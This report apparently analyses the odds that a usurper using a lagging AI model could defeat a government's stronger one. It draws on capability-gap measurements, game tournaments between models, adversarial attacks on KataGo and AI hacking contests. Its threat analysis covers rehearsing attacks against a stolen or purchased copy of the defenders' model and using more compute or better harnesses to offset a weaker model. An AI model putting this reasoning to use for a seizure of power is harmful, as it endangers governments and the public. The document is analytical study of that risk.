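Ordinary market data leave out messages that reach the exchange too late to win a trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) includes them, using every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. For each of the hundred largest companies, there was about one race a minute to reach the exchange first. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and the median was 46 millionths. An average race was worth about £2.

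Three firms won 54% of the races and six firms won 82%, but these firms also lost often. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%, while the second won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange before the winning one, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

A small disadvantage in speed can exclude a firm almost completely, while among the firms that are fast enough, luck strongly affects who wins a particular race. Both effects depend on the size of the lead relative to the random variation in arrival times. Suppose one firm is 10 microseconds faster on average, which is negligible compared with any human reaction time. If the difference in arrival times follows a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 100 microseconds, the faster firm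 wins 54% of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 microseconds, it wins 98% of the time.

A race to find something hidden works like the Bradley–Terry lottery and is much less sensitive to small differences in speed. A side that searches 10% faster wins only 52% of the time. A slightly better model should therefore give a side little advantage in a race to discover an unknown software flaw. It could give a large advantage once the flaw is public and both sides know what to do, provided that the model's speed limits how fast they can act. If a manager has to approve the repair, a faster model may make no difference.

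### Many small exchanges or a single event

With an edge of 51 to 49, the better side wins a single event 51% of the time, and nobody could detect the edge from that one result. Suppose instead that each side starts with 100 units and the loser of each round gives one to the winner until one side has none. The same edge in each round then gives the better side a 98% chance of winning. A long contest for territory or public support might resemble this second case. An arrest, or an order that soldiers either obey or refuse, happens once. A better model can still improve the odds of such an event, but there are no later rounds in which its advantage could add up.

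Real struggles combine steady advantage with rare events that can undo much of it. A side that wins 51% of exchanges and has 50 units normally wins the struggle 88% of the time. Suppose that after each exchange there is a one in a thousand chance that an unrelated event, such as a mutiny or a leader's death, ends the struggle, with either side equally likely to win. Because these struggles would otherwise last so long, about three-quarters of them end this way, and the stronger side's chance of winning falls to 60%.

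## How large are the gaps between current models, and do they hold from one contest to the next?

The calculations so far assumed the size of the stronger side's edge. Researchers measure the edge between real AI models by scoring them on large sets of tests and by having them play games against each other. A model that leads on the tests doesn't always win the games.

### Points on an index, months behind the frontier

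The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since late 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the new model's five-point lead was equal to about four months of progress at the usual pace. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

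For a usurper, the most important gap is probably the one between the frontier and the best open-weight model, because nobody can withhold a model that is free to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or eight index points, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had put the lag at three months, or seven points. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

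The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

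Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open-weight models are. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *how far behind are open models*, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune models to a public benchmark, and its questions can leak into training data, so private benchmarks may be a better guide to how models will perform in an unfamiliar contest.

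A gap in points is hard to convert accurately into a lag in months. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, closing an eight-point gap would take nearly seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months. It is safer to measure the gap and the lag separately, because frontier scores rise in jumps and may have risen faster than usual in early 2026. By most of these figures, a usurper who relies on the best open-weight model would be three to seven months behind the best closed model on the market. The lag would be longer if the defenders had a stronger, unreleased model.

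### Why index points don't fit Elo's formula

If these gaps are put straight into Elo's formula, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. With ratings of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, the formula gives Claude Fable 5.2 an expected score of 50.7%, so its lead would be almost no advantage. If Epoch AI had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 points and GPT-5 200, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would be 25 points apart, and the formula would give 53.6%.

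Elo ratings don't have this problem because their unit comes from the results of games, whereas index points come from tests without an opponent.

Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, turns these head-to-head votes into ratings on Elo's scale. A lead in these ratings predicts only how people will vote. A model might earn it by writing clearer or more flattering prose, which would not help it at chess.

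### Flat, then rising, then flat again

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to link general ability to skill in a particular contest. Below a certain level of general ability, g₁, a model is too weak to play the game properly, and small improvements make no difference. Above g₁, skill rises in a straight line. At a second level, g₂, the model reaches saturation and its skill levels off. If E₁ is the contest rating on the lower flat part and E₂ is the rating on the upper one, a model with general ability g has a contest rating of

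- E₁, if g is below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, if g is above g₂

The slope α is the number of contest points that each extra point of general ability brings:

α = (E₂ − E₁) / (g₂ − g₁)

Engels and colleagues tested this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding 1, 2, 3 or 4 to a shared count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can win by leaving the count at 1, 6, 11 and then 16. Whatever the opponent adds, the player can then add enough to make the two turns total 5, which brings the count to the next number in the series.

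Researchers asked language models to write programs that play a game, had the programs play each other, and used Chatbot Arena ratings to measure the models' general ability. As predicted, the programs' ratings were flat among the weakest models, rose with general ability, and then levelled off among the models that had found the winning method. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because Chatbot Arena ratings partly measure what people like rather than intelligence.

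Suppose one model leads another by 100 points of general ability and both are on the rising part. With a slope of 0.5, the leader is 50 contest points ahead and has an expected score of 57%. With a slope of 2, it is 200 points ahead and scores 76%. If the leader is 50 points above g₂ and its opponent is 50 points below, only half the gap counts, so the leader scores 64% even with a slope of 2. If both are above g₂, they are evenly matched however large the gap.

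The slope has the same effect as decisiveness in the Tullock formula, since both multiply the rating gap. Engels and colleagues applied their model to four games that represent one AI overseeing another, and found that the slope differed between games and between the two roles. Estimating a win rate from a lead in general ability therefore requires results from the same contest or a very similar one.

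### The same models at chess, poker and Werewolf

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports three tournaments between leading models of February 2026, run on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Eleven models played chess, ten played poker and eight played Werewolf, a party game about spotting liars. In each game, every model used the same harness, the software that connects a model to its task. The harness described the state of the game to the model in text and prompted it for a move. The models had no chess engine or other tools.

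Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour. The harness didn't list the legal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move. The researchers set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at zero, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rating, 1325. That gap implies odds of about 2,000 to 1 in Gemini's favour. Forty games are far too few to measure such odds directly, so the estimate depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply along a chain of opponents.

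The models were about level in the opening, according to the chess engine Stockfish, but differed more in the middle of the game. Weaker models also made far more illegal or badly formatted moves. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries a game, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2. Part of the gap in chess ratings therefore reflects how reliably a model keeps track of the board. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers started each game from one of 20 popular openings. Gemini 3 Flash moved just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and the other nine models kept their order.

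Poker involves much more luck, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair play 20,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, or 900,000 hands in total. They dealt each sequence of cards twice, swapping the players' seats, so that both models played the same cards. The models played in sessions of 100 hands and could review every earlier hand in the session, including the cards their opponent would normally have kept hidden.

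OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won the most money and was the only model to beat every rival, winning 57% to 76% of its matches against each. Those win rates correspond to rating gaps of 49 to 200 points. Gemini 3 Pro, the best chess player, lost money and finished eighth out of ten. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that had come last at chess, lost slightly less than Gemini, although the difference is within the margin of error.

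Gemini 3 Pro seems to have played too cautiously. When its opponent opened with a raise, it folded 44% of the time, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. This may also explain the tournament's biggest upset. GPT-5 mini lost far more money than any other model, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. It opened with a raise on 98% of the hands where it could, and the two Gemini models folded to such raises most often. Its reckless style probably happened to work against these two, though the other seven opponents punished it.

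The models that won more money also didn't always win more matches. Grok 4 came third in money because it took very large sums from weak players, but it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. A struggle for power is more like a match, because the margin of victory doesn't matter.

In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who choose a victim each night. Each day, the survivors argue in ordinary language and vote to expel someone. One villager can investigate another player each night, and a second can protect someone. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win if there are as many of them as villagers.

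When Gemini 3 Pro played all eight parts under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of games. When the researchers changed some details, such as who speaks first and what happens after a tied vote, the villagers' win rate fell to 57%. The players' ability was the same, so the rule changes alone caused the drop.

Over 31,472 games under the new rules, Gemini 3 Pro did best and GPT-5 mini did worst. Their ratings were only 151 points apart, which would give Gemini 3 Pro an expected score of 70% against GPT-5 mini. Each model's result also depended on its teammates, which must have narrowed the gap. The full results contained no cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. But when the researchers drew samples of 1,000 games, they found about two cycles per sample, so an apparent cycle can be noise.

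The table shows the eight models that played all three games. Poker winnings are in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings | Werewolf rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19 | 50 |
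| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | 96 |

Among these eight models, chess rankings do not predict poker rankings. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.02. It is 0.21 between poker and Werewolf and 0.62 between chess and Werewolf. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, but the reversals at the top and bottom are large. The two Claude models were the worst at chess, and both made money at poker.

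All three games require some strategic thinking, and a general test of ability would probably have given most of these models similar scores. Which differences between the models mattered, and how much, depended on the rules of each game.

### Ten games and newer models

In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) expanded Game Arena to ten games and 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. By November 2026, the models had played 147,015 matches, with more between closely matched models and fewer where the better model was already clear. The researchers calculated a rating for each game and an overall rating that weights every game equally. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led overall with 424 points, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. GPT-6 Luna came last with 78.

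Claude Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher than both Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on Epoch AI's index, which is also the average gap between open-weight and closed models. It scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra. To check how much these leads matter in games, the table uses Elo's formula to convert the game ratings into Fable 5.2's expected score against each model in the eight games that all four played. The second column gives the gap between the best and worst of the 39 models.

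| Game | Range of ratings | Against Claude Fable 5.1 (8 index points behind) | Against Gemini 4 Argon (8 behind) | Against GPT-6 Astra (5 behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1648 | 96% | 42% | 33% |
| Checkers | 1375 | 80% | 80% | 49% |
| Lines of Action | 1274 | 93% | 57% | 64% |
| Four in a Row | 995 | 77% | 36% | 66% |
| Dots and Boxes | 907 | 85% | 84% | 75% |
| Dark Hex | 544 | 60% | 29% | 56% |
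| Coin Game | 514 | 59% | 41% | 46% |
| Bargaining | 317 | 54% | 51% | 51% |
| Overall rating | 346 | 67% | 49% | 56% |

The first five are board games in which both players see everything. In Dark Hex the opponent's pieces are hidden, in Coin Game two teams compete on separate boards, and in Bargaining two players divide a set of items without knowing what the other values. The same 39 models played these eight games, so the range of general ability was the same in each, but the range of ratings was five times as wide in chess as in Bargaining.

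Fable 5.2 is the favourite against its predecessor, Fable 5.1, in every game, but its expected score ranges from 54% to 96%. If we measure general ability in index points, the rating gap between these two models is about 69 points per index point in chess and less than 4 in Bargaining.

Fable 5.2's equally large lead over Argon on the index is a much poorer guide to results in individual games. Fable 5.2 would score at least 80% in two of the games and less than 50% in four others. Successive versions of a model may share most of their strengths and weaknesses because the same developer trains them in similar ways, while another developer's model has different ones. If so, the index should predict results better when a usurper has stolen an older version of the defenders' model than when the usurper has downloaded another developer's model. Two pairings are too few to establish this, and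 Epoch AI and Game Arena may have run the models with different settings.

Across all the models, the average gap between two opponents is 235 rating points within a single game but 92 on the overall scale. These gaps correspond to expected scores of 79% and 63% for the stronger model. A model's good and bad games partly cancel out in its overall rating, so the overall ranking tends to understate how one-sided a particular contest will be.

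Gemini 4 Carbon, the overall leader, came last of all 39 models at Dots and Boxes, where its rating implies an expected score of less than 1% against Fable 5.2. It produced more than twice as many tokens per turn there as any other model, so the cause may be a technical problem, such as a limit on the length of its answers, rather than poor strategy, though either would hurt its results.

Plomecka and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings in an earlier release were 247 and 243. Opus 5 won 54 of their 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, and lost 13. But it lost all eight of their chess games and won only 82 of 200 poker matches. In most of the games where one model did better, that model also used 1.7 to 3 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as its opponent. Some of the difference in results may therefore come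 from how much each model reasoned rather than how well it could play.

The harness, the software built around a model, can matter almost as much as the model itself. Plomecka and colleagues reran eight older models with an updated harness between two releases of the ratings, and those models' overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points. The ratings of the 15 models they left unchanged moved by at most 27 points. The largest rise, for Claude Opus 4.6, was not far below the 124-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. A usurper with a lagging model could therefore make up part of the gap by building a better harness, unless the defenders had done the same.

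## When does a weaker player beat a much stronger one?

Under Elo's formula, a player rated 800 points below an opponent has an expected score of about 1%. Some players do far better because they have found a flaw in the stronger side's play or start with more resources. Someone trying to seize power with a lagging model might look for such a flaw or try to start with more resources.

### A novice that beats a champion

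In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, plays far better than any human when it has time to search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program learned by a method like AlphaZero's, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

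The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

A second attacker, trained against the repaired program, exploits a deeper flaw. It builds a small group of stones, gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often doesn't drop until one move before the capture.

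| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million search steps take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers gave KataGo a billion steps in each of five critical positions from games it had lost, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

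Apart from this trap, the attacker plays badly. It played over 2,300 games on a public server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

### Why ratings can't describe a cycle

The novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, a pattern that game theorists call non-transitivity. This cycle breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption that odds multiply. The attacker is favored over KataGo, at 4,096 search steps, by about 36 to 1. If the novice beats the attacker three times in four, then under that assumption the novice should be favored over KataGo by 3 × 36 = 108 to 1, but in reality the novice would have almost no chance.

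No set of Elo ratings can correctly predict results when players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 90% of the time. The three players have identical records, so they get identical ratings, and Elo's formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing. GPT-5 mini's poker wins against two better models were a milder case of the same problem.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are most common at middling skill. They compare a game to a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the amount of cycling. Average players have many different styles, and each style beats some and loses to others. Few styles survive near the peak, so the outcome there depends mostly on skill. The bottom is narrow too, because few strategies lose to everything.

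To test the idea, the researchers examined nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny board. For most games, they created about a thousand programs that searched to different depths, some of which tried to lose, and had them play one another. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape.

If the same held for conflicts between AI systems, such upsets should become rarer as models improve. KataGo is a counterexample, since it is far above human level and still part of a cycle. The two findings may be compatible. Czarnecki and colleagues mostly sampled general players that nobody had trained to beat a particular opponent, so they could easily have missed a rare trap. KataGo is also still well short of perfect play.

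Czarnecki and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Blotto, a game from military theory in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. Any predictable division has a counter, and players need a wider variety of strategies as they become more skilful. The researchers set Blotto aside because theorists invented it for study and people don't play it for fun. But a coup isn't a recreational game either, and both sides in a coup also hide where they have put their forces. We therefore have little reason to expect cycles to fade in coups as the two sides become more skilful.

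### Repairs that stop only the last attack

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring trap to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each.

After the developer's repair, the original attacker no longer won any games. After more training, using 8% as much compute as the defence, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on the same trap. Another attacker found a new trick, in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attacker won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 search steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

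For the second repair, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The final version of KataGo beat the first eight attackers, but the ninth still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but only 4% at 4,096, where the original attacker had won 97% against the unrepaired program. Repeated repairs combined with more search therefore made low-compute attacks much less effective.

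The third repair replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. An adapted attacker won 78% of games against the new program at 65,536 steps. All these programs learned by playing against themselves, which may be why they are all vulnerable.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a defender who survives the first use of an attack can probably stop the next one. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the balance favours attackers, because an attacker needs only one gap that the defender has failed to close. If a single surprise can decide the contest, the defender may lose before it can learn to resist the attack.

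### The same defenders against a different attacker

A defence can also fail badly against an opponent that wasn't trained to find its flaws. CAGE Challenge 4 is a benchmark in which a team of AI agents defends a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. Scores are negative because the defenders lose points when users can't work or the attacker does damage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited the benchmark's two reference defenders, H-MARL Expert and KEEP, in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*.

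A second attacker had the same set of actions as the standard one but chose them at different frequencies, which were set by hand. It took full control of machines sooner, returned more often to machines it already controlled, and spent more of its time doing damage.

| Defender | Score against the standard attacker | Score against the reweighted attacker |
|---|---|---|
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |
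| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |

This change is too large to be due to chance. KEEP's average over 100 simulated attacks has a standard error of about 6 points against the standard attacker and 32 against the other. The top two entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard are less than 5 points apart. We can infer very little from such a small lead about how either defender would perform against an unfamiliar opponent.

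Part of the drop must come from the new attacker being more destructive, which would hurt any defender. But the audit's figures imply that a simple rule-based defender that knew exactly which machines the attacker held would have scored about −275 against it. Much of the loss was avoidable in principle, though no real defender has such perfect knowledge. H-MARL also stayed ahead of KEEP, so the standard test ranked the two correctly even though it poorly predicted how much damage they would suffer.

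### What a one-off conflict would allow

One reply to the Go results is that the attackers had advantages a usurper would lack. Wang and colleagues' attacker played about a million training games against an opponent that never changed, and nobody can rehearse a coup that many times against the people they plan to overthrow. The attacker's training used 14% as much compute as KataGo's, although a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games.

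The usurper might be able to rehearse against the defenders' model, though. If it is a commercial model, the usurper can buy access, and if the usurper has stolen a copy, nobody outside will see the practice runs. An unreleased model that the usurper can't reach is much safer, because the usurper would then have to find a flaw in some other model and hope the defenders' model shared it.

Such flaws sometimes transfer to other programs. Without further training, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo. Those rates are remarkable for a novice-level player, but too low to rely on in a coup, where a failed attempt is hard to repeat. They would be more useful to a hacker who can try again. Twenty independent attempts with a 6.1% chance each would give a 72% chance of at least one success.

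People used the trick against new opponents more successfully than the attacking program did. A Go expert on the team studied the program's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team didn't run. So a usurper may not need a model that can carry out the attack if somebody can understand the attack.

People can also help the defence. Even novices can learn to avoid the ring trap, so a person who reviewed KataGo's critical moves might have caught the mistake. A second AI model might have missed it too, since several Go programs from different developers shared the flaw.

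The defenders can also look for flaws. If the usurper relies on an open-weight model, they can download it and practise against it for as long as they like. They would also have its parameters, which Wang and colleagues' attacker never saw. Hidden flaws therefore make the result less predictable, but they don't necessarily favour the side with the weaker model.

### Starting a knight or a queen ahead

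Chess players have long evened out mismatches by playing at odds, which means the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network chess engine far stronger than any human, now regularly plays strong humans this way. The table combines matches reported in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

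| Match | Leela plays without | Human's time | Leela won | Drawn | Human won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | fast | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | a knight | fast | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | a rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Club and master players, November 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |

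At fast speeds, an extra knight isn't nearly enough against the chess engine Leela, though it would normally be decisive between equal grandmasters. Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost to Leela 8.5–0.5 despite having an extra knight. In games with one minute per player, Leela played without its queen against opponents rated over 3000 on Lichess, and won 338, drew 50 and lost 58.

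Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, but Navara scored 70% and Liang 32%. Between the two matches, Leela's developers had switched to a network trained specially for games at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that this network also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws. Playing well with fewer resources is evidently a separate skill, which an engine that is superb at ordinary chess may not have mastered.

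Much of this skill lies in avoiding even trades. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to run the odds bots, points out that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The Tullock formula implies the same, because it depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources. With a decisiveness of 5, the side with more material would win 64% of the time at 9 to 8 and 75% at 5 to 4. A more skilful side with fewer resources should therefore keep the struggle complicated, since simplifying it helps the side with more.

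Simplifying is hard against a much better player. In the Jerusalem tournament, nobody who started a rook ahead won with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's scale, and some players at 90–92% lost. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for only a knight. Humans had three minutes plus one second a move, and their wins took more than 70 moves on average. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of Leela, by 20 to 14. But participants found draws fairly easy to get, and a draw would suit a government that needs only to stay in office.

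A large enough advantage should make up for weaker play in general, but it may not protect a player who keeps falling for the same trick. In Go, the weaker player can receive handicap stones, which go on the board before the game starts. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine of them would almost never lose, even to the best AI. Yet their Go expert gave a KataGo bot nine stones and still won with the ring trap.

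### How much time or material cancels a rating gap?

The Jerusalem results allow a rough estimate of how much extra material offsets a rating gap in chess. By Leela Chess Zero's estimate, a fair human opponent for Leela with 90 minutes would be rated about 2600 with an extra knight and about 2400 with an extra rook. On the same page, a missing knight counts as about three pawns and a missing rook as about four, so at this level one more pawn's worth of material offsets roughly 200 rating points.

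The humans' thinking time matters even more. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2321 when humans had 90 minutes and 2909 when leading grandmasters had three minutes. The difference in the humans' quality of play was about 600 points, according to the page. A player rated 2400 would have an even chance in the slow game but, by Elo's formula, only a 5% chance against a performance of 2909.

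We can turn such figures into an exchange rate. If each doubling of thinking time adds g rating points, a side that is d points behind needs

2^(d/g)

times as much time as its opponent. For KataGo's original network, Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 search steps adds 834 points. That is a fifty-fold increase, or 5.64 doublings, so each doubling adds 834/5.64 = 148 points. To make up a 200-point gap, the weaker side needs 2^(200/148), or about 2.6 times as much search.

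The table repeats the calculation for human chess players and for two engines, Dragon 2.0 and Stockfish 14. When a hobbyist doubled the engines' time per move, Dragon gained 68 points and Stockfish gained 38. The human figure assumes a 60-move game, in which the slow time limit allows 24 times as long as the fast one.

| Player | Points per doubling of time | Time needed to cancel a 200-point gap |
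|---|---|---|
| KataGo's original network | 148 | 2.6 times |
| Humans with an extra rook | 131 | 2.9 times |
| Dragon 2.0 | 68 | 7.7 times |
| Stockfish 14 | 38 | 38 times |

The 38 for Stockfish is probably too low, because each further doubling tends to add less than the one before.

If a coup is more like Go than like top-level computer chess, plotters could make up for a moderately worse model by running it two or three times as long. A government will usually have more computing power, but the plotters choose the date, so they can spend months on a plan that the defenders have only hours to answer. We have to use military records, rather than games, to estimate how far greater numbers make up for lower quality in battle.

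## When AI agents attack and defend networks at the same time, does the better one win?

Hacking competitions are closer to the usurper's case than board games are, because they test skills that both sides of a struggle for power might use. In a Jeopardy-style competition, teams solve fixed puzzles without an active opponent. In an attack-defence competition, each team runs its own copy of the same flawed software and tries to break into its opponents' copies while protecting its own. In both formats, a team proves it has broken in by capturing a flag, a secret string the organisers hide inside the system.

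Machines have competed in attack-defence contests since August 2016, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its Cyber Grand Challenge. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) recounts that seven racks of computers had to find flaws in programs they had never seen and attack one another's services without human guidance. The competitors now are general-purpose language models, each working through a harness.

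### Puzzles that don't fight back

Tang, Janis and colleagues wrote 17 new puzzles for a 24-hour Jeopardy-style competition at a university and also gave them to AI agents (*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, 2026). They tried three Claude models in each of four harnesses. The table shows how many puzzles each combination solved.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 |
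|---|---|---|---|
| A company's proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over the harnesses, the models solved 49%, 35% and 15% of the puzzles. Averaged over the models, the solve rate ranged from 12% to 49% depending on the harness, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model. Sonnet 4.5 in the worst harness did no better than Haiku 3.5 in the best one. The better harnesses let the model use an ordinary command line and install whatever tools it needed, while the others restricted it to a fixed or unfamiliar set. But Haiku 3.5 never solved more than three puzzles in any harness.

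*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), which reviews several benchmarks, reports that adding a harness improved results more than moving to the next generation of models. As in Game Arena, a better harness can partly make up for a weaker model.

The best agent in the university competition would have come second among the human teams. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, made a larger comparison in which AI-assisted and human-only teams attempted the same 36 puzzles. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best AI-assisted teams also worked three to four times faster. But a human team solved all 36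 puzzles, while the best AI team solved 32. Speed would matter more in contests where one break-in is enough than in those where a team has to get through every obstacle.

Strong teams also adopt AI first, which makes it hard to tell what the AI contributes. In Hack The Box's 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, compared with 16 of the next 75.

Puzzles stop separating stronger competitors from weaker ones once most competitors can solve nearly all of them. In a Hack The Box contest in March 2025, Anthropic's model Claude solved 19 of the 20 puzzles but finished 30th of 161 teams. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that such tests may be close to saturation and that evaluations should add active defenders, who can detect and counter an attack.

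### How a CyberArena match works

In CyberArena, every agent both attacks and defends. Researchers from 2077AI, three University of California campuses and other institutions published it in October 2026. The details here come from *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

Two agents play each match in three 20-minute rounds. Both run the same service, which has a deliberate flaw, and both attack and defend in real time. At the start of each round, the platform plants new flags on both sides and cancels the old ones, so an agent has to break in again to score again. Patches (repairs to the software) stay in place for the rest of the match, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second, and the attacker must then find another way in.

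A defender could stop every attack by switching its service off, so the platform regularly checks that the service still works. An agent's score gives equal weight to the rounds in which it captures a flag, the rounds in which it keeps its own, and the availability of its service.

The researchers prepared 40 tasks, 14 from well-known attack-defence competitions and 26 from published flaws in open-source software. For each task, they built a flawed version and a repaired one, then checked that a known attack worked only on the flawed version and that normal functions worked on both. AI agents reviewed the tasks for fairness and ways to cheat, and then people checked them.

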